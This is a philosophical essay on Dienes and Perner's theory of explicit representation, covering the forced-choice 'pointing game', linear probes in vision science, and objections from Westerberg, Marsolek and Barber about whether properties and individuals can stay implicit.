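# What a correct forced choice and a successful probe show about explicit representation

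## What it means to represent part of a fact explicitly

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something else, as a mark on a map stands for a church. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers attribute representations to people, animals and, lately, artificial neural networks, often based on their behaviour. For example, a child, a trained monkey or a robot with a camera might be shown a cat and a dog side by side and asked to point to the cat. If the system keeps choosing correctly with animals it has never seen before, it seems natural to conclude that it represents something about cats. It is harder to say exactly what it represents, because the fact that this animal is a cat has several parts, and a system may have an internal state for some of them and none for the others.

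The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner built a theory on that observation in their 1999 article *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*. They argued that a system that chooses correctly between a cat and a dog must represent at least the property of being a cat, whatever else it leaves out. Critics disputed this claim, and some objected to the way it divides a fact into parts.

### The parts of a fact

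The fact that this is a cat has three parts: a property (being a cat, written F), an individual (the particular animal, written b), and the attribution of the property to the individual, which philosophers call predication and write Fb. Predication is a separate part because a system can register properties without registering what they belong to. Suppose a system registers only white, black, cat and dog when it looks at a white cat beside a black dog. It would be in the same state if it looked at a black cat beside a white dog, because it doesn't record which color goes with which animal.

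Time is another part of a fact. The animal on the sofa may be a cat now, or the animal that sat there yesterday may have been one. Factuality is also a part: the system may mark a state of affairs as real, or as fictional, supposed or past. A child who pretends that a cushion is a cat attributes the property of being a cat to the cushion without believing that it is one. In *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, a later and plainer restatement of their theory, Dienes and Perner use memory to show why these parts matter. To recollect an event, a person has to represent it as having taken place in the past, but the right word can come readily to mind without any such representation. They add one more layer, the knower's own relation to the fact, so that a fully explicit piece of knowledge has the form "I know that it is a fact that this is a cat".

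Philosophers of language disagree about whether predication and factuality are separable. Reiland's *Predication and the Frege-Geach Problem* sets out the dispute. Peter Hanks holds that to attribute F to an object is already to take a stand that the object is F. He compares it to sorting marbles by colour, where putting a blue marble on the red pile is a mistake only if doing so commits the sorter to its being red. Scott Soames holds that attribution is neutral, so a thinker can entertain the thought and leave its truth open. Compound thoughts are a problem for Hanks. Someone who judges that the animal in the hedge is a cat or a fox has not judged that it is a cat, although attributing cathood to it is part of the thought. Reiland finds the marble argument convincing and looks for a way to keep it while allowing a person to grasp a thought without accepting it. Whether or not that works,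 the cat-or-fox case is reason enough to keep separate terms for predication and factuality.

### Dienes and Perner's definition

Before asking which parts of a fact are explicit, we need an account of how an internal state represents anything. Dienes and Perner consider a group of neurons that fires whenever a cat is near. The same neurons might also fire at a skunk on a dark night. If meaning were only correlation, the neurons would have correctly detected a cat-or-skunk-on-a-dark-night, and no state could ever misrepresent anything. So Dienes and Perner follow the philosopher Fred Dretske, who holds that a state represents cats if it has the function of indicating cats. On this account, firing at the skunk is an error. Evolution or learning can give a state its function, and so can the makers' intentions in the case of a map or a machine.

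By their definition, a system represents a distinction explicitly only if there is a corresponding distinction in whatever carries the representation, such as ink, neurons or circuits. Their example is a device that goes into one state in front of a cat and another in front of a dog. Because the two states differ, the device represents the difference between cat and dog explicitly. But the cat state means that *this*, the thing in front of the sensors, is a cat, and nothing inside the device varies with which individual cat it is. The individual is therefore implicit, because it is part of the content but has no internal state of its own. The angle of a honeybee's dance likewise varies with the direction of the nectar, so the direction is explicit, but the fact that the dance is about nectar is implicit because nothing in the dance varies to indicate it.

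An explicit representation is an internal state whose function is to indicate the thing in question. Whatever must hold for that state to mean what it does, but has no state of its own, is implicit. Ordinary speech also conveys things implicitly. "The present king of France is bald" conveys that France has a king, though no word asserts it, and calling someone a bachelor conveys that he is unmarried.

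Calling someone a bachelor does not convey that he has DNA, though every bachelor does. The commentator Hampton had suggested that the theory would count such facts as implicit too. In *Deconstructing RTK*, their reply to critics, Perner and Dienes (1999) answer that a fact is implicit only if the explicit part needs it to have its meaning. They argue that if human cells had no DNA, the whole world would be different, not just the meaning of a word. They exclude remote logical consequences on similar grounds, since a mathematician who knows the axioms of arithmetic does not implicitly know every theorem. They concede that nobody has a settled way of telling a concept's defining features from its merely typical ones, and that they rely on linguistic intuition. The implicit half of the definition is therefore less precise than the explicit half. This matters little for the cat and the dog,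 because it is hard to see how "this is a cat" could mean what it does without some "this".

The implicit part also plays a causal role. Some commentators had read the theory as denying this, and Perner and Dienes answered that the explicit part plays its causal role inside the system, while the implicit part plays its role in the system's surroundings. The particular cat puts the device into its cat state, and if no real cat were there, saying "cat" and smiling would be the wrong thing to do.

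Representing part of a fact explicitly requires neither consciousness nor speech. A map represents a town explicitly without being aware of anything, although psychologists often call knowledge explicit when a person can put it into words. Dienes and Perner connect consciousness with their top layer, in which a person represents that she knows the fact, but explicit representation at the lower layers doesn't settle whether consciousness is involved.

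### Two other senses of "explicit"

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, judged explicitness by how much computation a system must still do before it has the information. A reader gets the number five at once from the numeral 5, but has to work it out from "the fifth root of 3125", so the phrase encodes the number less explicitly. On this view explicitness comes in degrees and depends on who is reading, since someone who knows the powers of five by heart can simply recall the root. Kirsh's strict criterion was constant time, meaning that the work of getting at the information does not grow with the size of the problem. *Explicitness with psychological ground* uses Kirsh's names for the rival approaches, a structural view and a process view, and proposes a view of its own in between, with a structural requirement and a sliding scale.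 Dienes and Perner are nearer the structural side, since they ask which distinctions the medium contains and what those distinctions are for.

Visual neuroscience has a third usage. Suppose a researcher records the firing rates r₁, r₂, … rₙ of n neurons while a monkey looks at pictures. A linear readout multiplies each rate by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold θ:

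w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ > θ

If some choice of weights puts the total above the threshold for pictures of cats and below it for all other pictures, the recorded activity contains the information "cat" in a linearly readable form. The formula is appealing because a single neuron could compute something close to it.

*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) uses geometry to explain why this standard is demanding. If each neuron's firing rate is one axis of a space, every glimpse of an object is a point in that space. The points for one face, seen from every angle and distance and in every light, form a curved surface. In the retina, with its million or so output cells, the surfaces for two faces are crumpled together like two sheets of paper, and no flat plane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox say that the retina "implicitly contains" the information about which face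 it is, but in a bad format. Further along, in the inferior temporal cortex, the surfaces are flatter and a plane can pass between them. DiCarlo, Cox and their collaborators found that linear classifiers could identify an object's category from about 200 neurons there, despite changes in the object's position and size. More powerful non-linear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from the primary visual cortex, an early stage of processing.

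In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) write that the visual system cannot create information about an object as signals pass through it, but can only reformat that information to make it "more explicit", meaning available to simple weighted summation. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) use the word similarly in *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, where it refers to linearly decodable information about an object's position, size and pose. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) quote researchers who define "explicit" this way, and observe that information is explicit in this sense only relative to some procedure for reading it out.

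A linear readout resembles Kirsh's criterion, with the permitted computation fixed in advance at one weighted sum. But Kirsh's measure depends on what the system itself can do, whereas suitable weights for a linear readout may exist even if nothing in the system applies them. Dienes and Perner's definition depends on function, which neither of these senses mentions.

### A case where the senses disagree

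The vision scientist David Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit. In the passage that *Definition of Representation by Marr* reproduces, he noted that this leaves other information less explicit, and that it may become hard to recover. For example, the numeral 2021 shows the number's size directly, but finding its prime factors takes a search. Writing the number as 43 × 47 shows its factors, but finding its size then requires multiplication.

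Suppose a stock-keeping machine stores the number of screws in a bin as prime factors, and that no count has prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. The machine has three slots, one for how many times each prime occurs, so it stores 360, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5, as (3, 2, 1). The designers meant each slot to indicate how often its prime occurs, and the three together to indicate the count. How many times 3 occurs as a factor is explicit in every sense, because a slot exists to indicate it, the machine can use that slot directly, and a readout needs only that one value.

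The count is explicit by Dienes and Perner's definition, because each count puts the slots in a different arrangement and the arrangement's function is to indicate the count. Yet a machine that has to print "360" on a label must first multiply, and no weighted sum of the slots yields the count.

A weighted sum of the slots does yield the logarithm of the count, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying numbers. With weights of 0.69, 1.10 and 1.61, the natural logarithms of two, three and five, the total for 360 is about 5.88. The logarithm of 300 is about 5.70, so a linear readout can be used to determine whether a bin holds more than 300 screws, even if the machine has no circuit that computes this sum and no state whose function is to indicate large stocks.

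The reverse is true of whether the screws will divide evenly into packs of ten. The machine can answer with very little computation, by checking that the first and last slots are both above zero, but a linear readout cannot. Four is (2, 0, 0), twenty-five is (0, 0, 2), and ten, at (1, 0, 1), lies exactly halfway between them, so any flat boundary that puts four and twenty-five on the "no" side puts ten there too.

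| Information about the count | Function of indicating it (Dienes and Perner) | Usable with almost no further work (Kirsh) | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many threes it contains | yes | yes | yes |
| The count itself | yes | no | no |
| Whether it exceeds 300 | no | no | yes |
| Whether ten divides it | no | yes | no |

So the claim that a system "explicitly represents" cats can be true in one sense and false in another, even when people agree about what is inside the system. Unless labeled otherwise, "explicit" here has Dienes and Perner's meaning.

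### The tests

Researchers cannot directly observe the function of a state in a brain or a network, so they rely on tests, some of which measure or change internal states. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as being a cat, from a system's internal states. If it succeeds on fresh examples, the property is decodable from those states. An intervention changes an internal state to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. DiCarlo and colleagues cite intervention experiments on monkeys, in which artificially activating neurons in the inferior temporal cortex biased what the animals reported seeing.

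In other tests, the experimenter asks the system questions, and the wording determines whether the test is direct or indirect. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" for an instant. "Which word did I just flash?" is a direct test because it refers to the flash. "Name a milk product" is an indirect test because it doesn't mention the flash, although the flash can make "butter" a more likely answer.

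In a naming task, the experimenter presents a single item and the system says what kind of thing it is. In a forced choice, the system must pick one of the items on offer, usually two. The two tests divide the fact Fb differently between the experimenter and the system. In the naming task, the experimenter supplies the individual, such as the animal on the table, and the system supplies the property by answering "cat". In the forced choice, the experimenter supplies the property by asking for the cat, and the system supplies the individual by pointing to one of the animals. We need a further argument to show that a system that points correctly also represents the property.

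## The argument that choosing between items requires the property

Dienes and Perner base their argument on a game that the philosopher Peter Strawson described in 1959. One player presents an object, and the other calls out what it is, such as "cat" or "dog". Strawson was interested more widely in speech that mentions no particular thing. As Xiaoqiang Han explains, he used the term "feature-placing" for sentences such as "it is raining here", which report that some general kind of stuff is present at a place and time. A player who calls out "cat" doesn't pick out a particular object either, at least not in words.

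Dienes and Perner (1998), in the manuscript of *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, hold that the call still expresses a complete fact. A listener who knows the game learns that the particular object in front of the player is a cat. But the player would say the same word in front of any other cat. Like the cat state of the device that tells cats from dogs, the word makes the property explicit but leaves implicit both the individual and the attribution of the property to that individual.

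Leaving the individual implicit can lead to mistakes. Suppose the listener hears "cat" from the next room and walks in just after the first player has swapped the cat for a dog. The listener will apply the word to the dog, and nothing in the word can correct the mistake. Dienes and Perner make the general point using the philosopher John Perry's term "unarticulated constituents", which means parts of what someone knows that have no counterpart in the representation. Inferences from such knowledge are valid only while the context in which it arose stays the same.

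### The pointing game

In a second version of the game, the player sees two animals and points to the cat. The gesture varies with the individual but not with the property, since a player looking for the dog would also point left or right. An onlooker who heard the question can infer that the chosen animal is a cat, but one who missed it learns only which animal the player chose. The gesture therefore communicates the individual explicitly and the property implicitly, the reverse of the naming game.

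Dienes and Perner argue that the player's knowledge needs a state for "cat" as well as one for "this one", because she has to know more than her gesture has to convey. The question includes the word "cat", but she has to find out from the animals themselves which one is a cat. To do that, they write, she "must be able to go into a cat/no-cat state for each individual" before she can decide where to point.

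They put the argument in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The player reliably points to the cat, whichever side it is on, and does so with animals she has never seen before.
2. She can do this only if, before pointing, she goes into one state for an animal that is a cat and a different state for an animal that is not.
3. Those states have the function of indicating whether an animal is a cat, because she uses them to choose where to point.
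4. A system represents a property explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that property.
5. Therefore, the player represents the property of being a cat explicitly.

Premise 1 describes what an experimenter can observe. It includes precautions against a player who always points left, or who has memorised which animals earn a reward. Premise 4 is Dienes and Perner's definition. Premise 3 could be wrong about which property the player represents. If every cat in the test is smaller than every dog, her state may indicate being small rather than being a cat, and the experimenter will need to test her with a large cat and a small dog to find out.

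The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which requires less than it seems to. In a footnote, Dienes and Perner say that explicit representation requires a system with at least two states, one for the fact and another for its negation or for "staying noncommittal". So an alarm that goes off for cats and stays silent for everything else would be enough, and the player doesn't need a state that means "not a cat". She also doesn't need to examine every animal. If she knows that exactly one of the two is a cat, she can look only at the one on the left and point right if the alarm stays silent. But she still needs a cat state for one of the animals, which is enough for the conclusion.

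Premise 2 excludes a player who registers "left" when the cat is on the left and "right" when it is on the right without first registering anything about the animals. It is hard to see how such a player could keep up with the cat as it changed sides, except by luck or by reading the experimenter's face. The premise is more open to doubt in assuming that the player first decides whether an individual animal is a cat. A player might compare the two animals and pick the more catlike one without deciding whether either is a cat.

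Dienes and Perner conclude from the pointing game that anyone who explicitly represents the individual to which she attributes a property must also explicitly represent the property. The reverse doesn't hold, since the player of the naming game needs to represent only the property explicitly. Barber challenged this asymmetry with a counterexample, while Westerberg and Marsolek denied that either the individual or the property can stay implicit.

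### A similar asymmetry in infants

The developmental psychologists Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel (2020) argue for a related asymmetry on other grounds. In *Coming from a world without objects*, they claim that reference to objects presupposes reference to features, such as shapes and colours, but not the other way round. To refer to a feature, a child needs only to tell features apart, notice similarities and react to them consistently. To refer to an object, she must also be able to treat it as the same object as before or as a different one, even if its appearance changes. This requires keeping track of places and times. They suggest that children acquire this ability by learning words like "this" and "that". A child may call something "this" while her father, across the room, calls it "that", so the two words must stand for something other than a feature.

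Hildebrandt and colleagues think infants up to about a year old register features and patterns of features without representing individual objects. They cite studies in which infants who learn something about one object from an adult apply it to any object that looks similar. The psychologists Csibra and Gergely regard this habit as a special human adaptation for learning general facts. Hildebrandt and colleagues think it is simply what one would expect from a child who can't refer to a particular object.

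Many developmental psychologists believe, based on experiments, that infants do individuate objects. Xu and Carey showed ten-month-olds an object that came out from behind one screen and went back, and then an identical-looking object that did the same at a second screen. When the experimenters removed the screens, the infants looked longer if there was only one object, as though they had expected two. Since the objects looked the same, the infants couldn't have used intrinsic features to tell that there were two. Van de Walle and colleagues had infants search a box after watching two different objects come out of it and go back in. Twelve-month-olds searched longer when they found only one object, whether they had seen the two together or one after the other. Ten-month-olds did so only if they had seen both at once. Hildebrandt and colleagues reply that sensitivity to features can explain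 the main results of this kind, and they propose new experiments in which features wouldn't help.

Even if they are right, their asymmetry is weaker than the one Dienes and Perner need. It would imply that a child has to register some features before she can refer to any object, but not that a child who points to the cat has registered that it is a cat. The features that let her keep track of the animal may not be the ones the experimenter asked about.

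### The permitted combinations

Dienes and Perner extend their rule to the other parts of a fact. If each of four parts (property, individual, predication and factuality, which here includes time) could be explicit or implicit independently of the rest, there would be sixteen combinations. They think only five are possible for knowledge, and they group these into four cases.

| Case | Explicit | Implicit |
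|---|---|---|
| 1 | property | individual, predication, factuality |
| 2a | property, individual | predication, factuality |
| 2b | property, predication | individual, factuality |
| 3 | property, individual, predication | factuality |
| 4 | property, individual, predication, factuality | none |

The whole table follows from two rules. The property is always explicit, and factuality is explicit only if everything else is. Individual and predication can each be explicit or implicit regardless of the other, which is why Dienes and Perner call the hierarchy partial.

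Case 1 is the player of the naming game. Case 2a is harder to picture, because a player with a cat state "for each individual" seems to have attributed the property to an individual already, which would put her in case 3. Whether she has may depend on how she looks at the animals. Suppose she looks at one animal at a time and points at the one she is looking at when the cat state occurs. She needs a state for the property and a state for left or right, but the direction of her gaze connects them, and no separate state records the connection. If she takes in both animals at once, something inside her has to keep track of which one the cat state belongs to, and that is explicit predication. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a correct choice alone whether the predication is explicit.

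Case 2b comes from another version of the naming game. Someone asks, "Does b have the property F?", and the player answers "does" or "doesn't". The question supplies the individual and the property, so the answer makes only the predication explicit. As in the pointing game, the player needs more than her answer conveys. She has to distinguish F from not-F to reply, so the property must be explicit in her. But if there is only one object in front of her, she doesn't need a state that distinguishes it from others, so the individual can stay implicit. An airport metal detector with a green light and a red light is a rough analogy. The lights show whether the passenger has metal, but nothing in the machine varies with which passenger is standing there. Dienes and Perner mention this case for completeness and set it aside for the rest of their article.

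Their argument about factuality starts with the very simple kind of mind that Perner had earlier attributed to young infants. It has a single model of the world and acts on everything in the model as though it were true. Such a mind doesn't need to mark anything as a fact. It also can't safely represent anything false, so a child with this kind of mind who pretended that a banana was a telephone might come to believe it.

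One remedy is to keep pretence in a separate store. The knowledge store contains "this is a banana", the pretence store contains "this is a telephone", and the child acts on one or the other depending on whether she is playing. Dienes and Perner accept that this might be adequate for switching in and out of play. But it doesn't explain how the child can know what she is pretending. To know that, she needs the pretence in her knowledge store too, with a label, in effect "it is not a fact that this is a telephone", so that she doesn't mistake it for the truth. A mind that can attach such a label represents factuality explicitly.

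Dienes and Perner say that explicit factuality requires everything below it, because the label has to be attached to something. A child can't decide whether this banana is really a telephone or only a pretend one unless she can represent the banana, the property of being a telephone, and the attribution of one to the other. They make the same argument about time, where only the present can be left implicit. To tell whether a traffic light is green now or was green a moment ago, a system must represent the light, the colour and the link between them, and mark that link as present or past. They cite evidence, which Perner reviewed in 1991, that pretend play, an understanding of change over time and an understanding of pictures all emerge at about eighteen months. We would expect this if all three depend on the ability to mark a state of affairs as other than current reality, although abilities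 can appear at the same age for other reasons.

The next layer of the hierarchy, above the fact itself, is the knower's relation to that fact. When a player replies "I know", someone who heard the question can tell she means that she knows this is a cat, though her reply leaves the cat implicit. But she has to judge whether it is a fact that this is a cat before she can conclude that she knows it. Some parts of this layer also vary independently, since she can represent that she takes something to be true without representing how she came to believe it, or the reverse.

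Dienes and Perner use the same reasoning at every level of their hierarchy. If a system has to settle one question before it can answer another, they infer that it has a state for the answer to the first. The whole hierarchy therefore depends on the kind of inference used in premise 2. If a system could choose correctly without judging each animal individually, that would raise doubts about the hierarchy as well as the pointing game.

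### One representation at a time

Dienes and Perner caution that the constraints apply only within a single representation. A person can have two representations at once, which together can form a pattern that the table rules out.

Suppose a woman finds half of a torn note from her neighbour and gathers that there is some news about a cat. While she is reading, an animal passes at the edge of her vision and puts her into a cat state, but she forms no representation of that particular animal. She now has two representations. The one from the note is explicit up to the level of knowing, because she explicitly represents that she knows some fact about a cat. In the one caused by the animal, only the property of being a cat is explicit, and it remains implicit that the passing animal is one. The case looks like a counterexample because knowing is explicit while the individual is implicit, but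 the two belong to different representations. Her knowledge from the note would mean the same whatever the passing animal was, so it doesn't implicitly include anything about that animal.

The caution is reasonable, but it makes the hierarchy difficult to refute. A researcher who finds someone with explicit factuality and an implicit individual must also show that both belong to the same representation. Dienes and Perner's test is whether the lower fact must hold for the higher representation to have its meaning, and behaviour alone will seldom answer a question about meaning.

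### Consciousness, speech and component properties

The argument concludes only that the player represents the property explicitly, not that she is conscious of it. For Dienes and Perner, being conscious of it would also take a thought about her own mental state, such as "I see that this is a cat". Their example of an explicit property without such a thought is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they deny seeing. Some patients can reliably indicate whether a shape in their blind field is a square or a circle, but Dienes and Perner see no evidence in this that anything more than "square" or "circle" is explicit. The patient chooses between two words for one object, not between two objects, so the test resembles the naming game more than the pointing game.

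The player need not be able to put the property into words either. In *Explicitness and predication*, the linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy (1999) objected that predication is basically a linguistic notion, so a theory built on it makes it hard to credit animals with knowledge of facts. Perner and Dienes answered that explicit predication requires only enough structure to link a property to whatever has it. The property can be an image. People recognise many faces by visual details they can't describe, and they can still attribute that look to the person in front of them. On this view, an animal that can keep track of which property goes with which object is already predicating, even without language. Perner and Dienes add that their analysis was partly meant to help researchers design experiments that don't depend on language.

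A system can also represent a property explicitly without representing its parts explicitly. It could have one undivided state for "bachelor" and no separate states for "male" and "unmarried". Another commentator, Overskeid, thought that representing a compound property automatically makes its components explicit. In reply, Perner and Dienes cite an experiment by Roberts and MacLeod, in which people learned to recognise members of a category such as "red triangle". The experimenters then showed them shapes without colour and asked which ones might belong. People who had learned with full attention did just as well at picking out the triangles as possible members, while people who had learned with their attention elsewhere did rather poorly. Perner and Dienes conclude that the distracted learners had a state for the combination but couldn't separate it into its parts. This inference requires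 that the distracted learners had learned the category, since someone who had learned nothing would also do poorly. If the inference holds, a player who can find the cat may be unable to answer questions about its ears or whiskers, and her failure would not be evidence against her having a cat state.

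## Two objections to the asymmetry between property and individual

Dienes and Perner concluded that the player who points to the cat needs a state for the property, but that the player who says "cat" needs none for the individual. Two of the commentaries published with their 1999 article objected to this difference. The psychologists Carmen Westerberg and Chad Marsolek argued that the player who says "cat" also needs a state for the individual. The philosopher Alex Barber argued that a player can have a state for the individual and none for the property.

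### Whether naming requires the individual

Westerberg and Marsolek (1999), in *Questioning explicit properties of implicit individuals in knowledge representation*, turned the argument about pointing against the claim about naming. They accept that the pointing player has to represent the property, but the argument for this depends on what she has to know, not on what her response conveys. By the same reasoning, the naming player seems to have to represent the individual too. The animals appear one after another. If the second was a dog and the third is a cat, "cat" is the right answer only because the question is now about the third. So the player has to represent that "cat" applies to this animal and not to the one before or after it.

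If these objections are right, property, individual and predication are explicit together or not at all. Only two of the five combinations that Dienes and Perner allow would remain, those in which all three are explicit. The naming game, their model of the most implicit kind of knowledge, would no longer be an example of it.

To answer the objection, Dienes and Perner need to show that naming requires less knowledge than pointing does. It isn't enough that the word "cat" is the same for every cat. The pointing gesture is also the same for every property the experimenter might ask about, and they didn't conclude from this that the pointing player lacks a state for the property.

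In their reply, Perner and Dienes describe how a person can answer correctly without attributing the property to anything, by saying whatever comes to mind first. Their example comes from experiments that Westerberg and Marsolek had also discussed, in which colour words are flashed too briefly for people to report seeing them. Suppose there are four colour words, and without a flash each is equally likely to come to mind first. If a flash raises the chance for the flashed word from 25 to 40 per cent, a person who says the first colour she thinks of will be right 40 per cent of the time. She needs no state that stands for this flash as opposed to the previous one, because the latest flash has the strongest effect on her just by being the latest.

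The same mechanism could produce almost perfect answers in the naming game, because an animal in plain view affects the player much more strongly than a word she can barely see. Nothing in her has to keep track of which thing she is answering about, as long as there is only one in front of her at a time, and the same is true of the airport metal detector. Dienes and Perner make a similar point in a footnote to their later chapter on metacognition. A state for "butter" functions as knowledge of a particular event only in a supporting context, such as a test in which the experimenter has just flashed a word and allows the person to guess.

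Westerberg and Marsolek's requirement does hold when the context helps less. If the experimenter asks which animal came before this one, a player with only a cat state and a dog state can't answer. She may also have difficulty if the animals appear so quickly that her state for one is still active when the next arrives. Unless the newer state is reliably stronger, she then needs a way to tell which state belongs to the animal in front of her.

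Perner and Dienes also concede that the person in the flashed-word experiment goes on to infer that the colour she thought of was the one on that trial, and that this inference attributes the colour to a particular event. They insist only that the inference happens some time after perception. So when a person gives a considered answer to "What is this?", Westerberg and Marsolek may be right about her state as she answers, even if Dienes and Perner are right about the perceptual state that prompted the answer. A device that prints "cat" as soon as its cat state occurs makes no such inference, so the concession doesn't apply to it.

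### The spotlight game

*Individuals, properties, and the explicitness hierarchy* (Barber, 1999) bases its objection on a variant of the naming game. The player sees several people, and at each turn a spotlight falls on one of them. She calls out that person's name. If she calls out "Anna", a listener who knows the rules learns that Anna is in the spotlight.

The player has one state for Anna and another for Boris, so the individual is explicit. But she doesn't need a state that distinguishes highlighted people from others. She looks where the light is, recognises the face and says the name, relying on the listener to take the name as referring to whoever is in the light. In the original game the player says "cat" and the setting shows which thing is a cat, whereas here she says "Anna" and the setting shows what is true of Anna. Barber concludes that there is no hierarchy of explicitness.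 In effect, he adds a row to Dienes and Perner's table that their rules forbid, in which the individual is explicit and the property implicit.

One might object that being Anna is itself a property, so the player is still naming a property and the game is the original one with "Anna" in place of "cat". But accepting this removes the distinction between properties and individuals that the hierarchy is about. If being a certain individual counts as having a property, the pointing player's state for "the one on the left" is also a state for a property, and the claim that individuals require properties becomes trivial.

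A more serious worry is that something in the player has to respond to the light, or her eyes wouldn't go to the right person. This response might count as a state whose function is to indicate who is highlighted. We can avoid the problem by changing the game. Suppose the player looks through a long tube, which the experimenter aims at one person at a time. She names whoever she sees, and an informed listener can learn from her answer who is at the end of the tube. Nothing inside her has to distinguish that person from the others, because she never sees the others.

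Barber did think that some asymmetry appears to hold on one reading of "implicit" and "explicit". He connected it with the difference between belief about a thing (*de re*) and belief under a description (*de dicto*). For example, a woman who believes that whichever cat won this year's show must be well groomed, without knowing which cat won, has a belief under a description. If she is looking at Felix and believes of him that he is well groomed, her belief is about a thing. A description is made up of properties, so a person can have a belief under a description without having a particular individual in mind. But this difference between two kinds of belief doesn't imply that a person who has a particular individual in mind must have a separate state for every property she attributes to it.

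### Perner and Dienes's reply to Barber

Perner and Dienes called the spotlight game an intriguing counterexample. Barber had anticipated two replies and considered neither viable, so they offered a different one. They said that the counterexample seems to work only for special properties. In their view, being highlighted describes an interaction between Anna and the people playing the game more than a property of Anna. The light makes the player attend to Anna, so the player can leave implicit the fact that she is highlighted. They concluded that, in general, whether something can stay implicit depends on how it is causally related to the observer.

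This fits their account of the original game, in which the particular cat is an implicit part of what the player represents because it caused her cat state. In the spotlight game, the light has a similar role in causing her to say "Anna".

But the lesson applies to many more properties than being highlighted. Suppose an animal shelter houses cats and dogs, and the player knows each animal by the markings on its face. The experimenter brings out only the cats, one at a time, and the player names them "Felix", "Misty" and so on. A listener who knows how the experimenter chooses the animals learns that Felix is a cat. The player may have no state that distinguishes cats from dogs, and she may not have noticed that the dogs never appear. Being a cat is clearly a property of the animal itself, but it can still direct the player's attention to Felix because the experimenter checks for it on her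 behalf.

One could object that only the listener knows that Felix is a cat, and that the player's "Felix" doesn't represent this even implicitly. But the same could be said about the spotlight, where Perner and Dienes accepted that the player implicitly represents being highlighted. They need a reason to accept that case and reject this one. The difference between properties of an object and properties of an interaction doesn't provide one, because in both games someone or something other than the player uses the property to select the individual.

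A simpler rule accounts for all of these games. A system needs a state for whatever it has to find out for itself, and it can leave implicit whatever the setting fixes. In the naming game, the experimenter chooses the animal, so the individual can stay implicit. In the spotlight game, the person working the light chooses whom to highlight, so the property can stay implicit. In the pointing game, the player has to find the cat, so she needs a state for the property of being a cat. This rule treats individuals and properties alike, as Barber thought we should, but the argument about pointing still holds.

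One of Dienes and Perner's favourite examples can also be read in Barber's way. In the honeybee's dance, the direction is explicit, and the fact that the dance is about nectar is implicit. *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa* compares the dance with knowledge in which only a property is explicit. But if the dance means that a certain place has nectar, then the place is the individual, having nectar is the property, and the individual is explicit. A bee that follows the dance could have a state that varies with the direction but none that varies with whether there is nectar there. The property hasn't attracted her attention, because she hasn't been to the place yet.

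We could equally take the dance to mean that the nectar has the property of being in that direction, which fits the order that Dienes and Perner proposed. The angle of the dance doesn't favour either reading. For a signal this simple, there may be no fact about which part is the individual and which is the property. If so, a rule about the order in which they become explicit would not apply to it.

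### Whether an individuating property is enough

Perner and Dienes also argued that even if highlighting is an exception, an asymmetry remains, because an observer can't identify any individual without explicitly representing some property that singles it out from others in the observer's mind. The spotlight player doesn't need a state that represents being highlighted, but she does need one that represents Anna's face, voice, or whatever else she recognises Anna by.

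This is plausible but weaker than the original claim. Dienes and Perner had said that anyone who explicitly represents the individual to which she attributes a property must explicitly represent *that* property. They now say that she must explicitly represent some property or other. In the spotlight game, the property that individuates Anna (her appearance) is explicit, but the property attributed to her (being highlighted) isn't. So the new claim is true of the game and the original claim is false.

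The same gap appears in the pointing game, where the player might single out an animal as the one on the left. The new claim then implies that she has a state for being on the left, but not that she has one for being a cat. To conclude that she has a cat state, we need the original argument. The new claim would be enough on its own only if she singled the animal out as a cat.

In later work on how children understand belief, Perner himself separated the two roles that a property can play. In *Mental files and belief*, Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015) suppose that people keep information about each object in a "mental file". Individuating information fixes which object the file is about, and predicative information is what the person thinks about that object. A file might single out its object as a butterfly and record that it is orange. Each file singles out its object in only one way but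 can record any number of other facts about it. An adult can have two files for one object, such as a rubber die that is also an eraser, and can link them so that information passes between them.

Perner and colleagues found that the role a property plays matters to children. They tested 51 children between three and a half and seven years old, using a ball that rattled when shaken. A puppet saw the ball go into a first box and also learned that it was a rattle. Later the experimenter hid the object in her hands, called it a rattle and moved it to a second box. Since the puppet knew the ball was the rattle, it should have looked for the ball in the second box. Children who understood that others can have false beliefs, but not yet that others can have beliefs about beliefs, said the puppet would look in the first. Their difficulty disappeared when the experimenter described the ball as "a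 thing that rattles" instead of "a rattle".

The two descriptions give nearly the same information about the ball. Perner and colleagues propose that a new label such as "rattle" makes the child open a new file, whereas "a thing that rattles" adds an entry to the file she already has for the ball. They review earlier experiments that show a similar pattern. Children aged four to six had trouble predicting where a puppet would look for an eraser when one of the erasers looked like a die, but had no trouble predicting where it would look for a long stick when one of the long sticks was partly hidden. These findings concern how children keep track of what someone else knows, so they don't directly show how a child singles out an object she is looking at. But they do suggest that individuating an object by a property and attributing a property to it are different operations. If so, evidence that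 a system uses one property to individuate an object isn't evidence that it attributes another property to that object.

Vision scientists study a related distinction in perception. An "object file" is a perceptual representation that tracks an object over time and stores information about its features. In *Probing the language of perception*, Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026) ask whether object files treat individuating features differently from others. They conclude that object files distinguish the features that make an object pop out of a display from ancillary ones.

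Even the weaker claim is open to dispute. Some vision scientists hold that the visual system can lock on to a few objects at once, and follow them as they move and change, without first encoding any of their properties. If they are right, a system can represent an individual without representing any property that individuates it. Perner and Dienes might answer that the system must at least register where each object is, and that location is a property. But the more kinds of information they count as properties, the less informative the claim becomes, and if locking on to an object involves a property by definition, no experiment could refute the claim.

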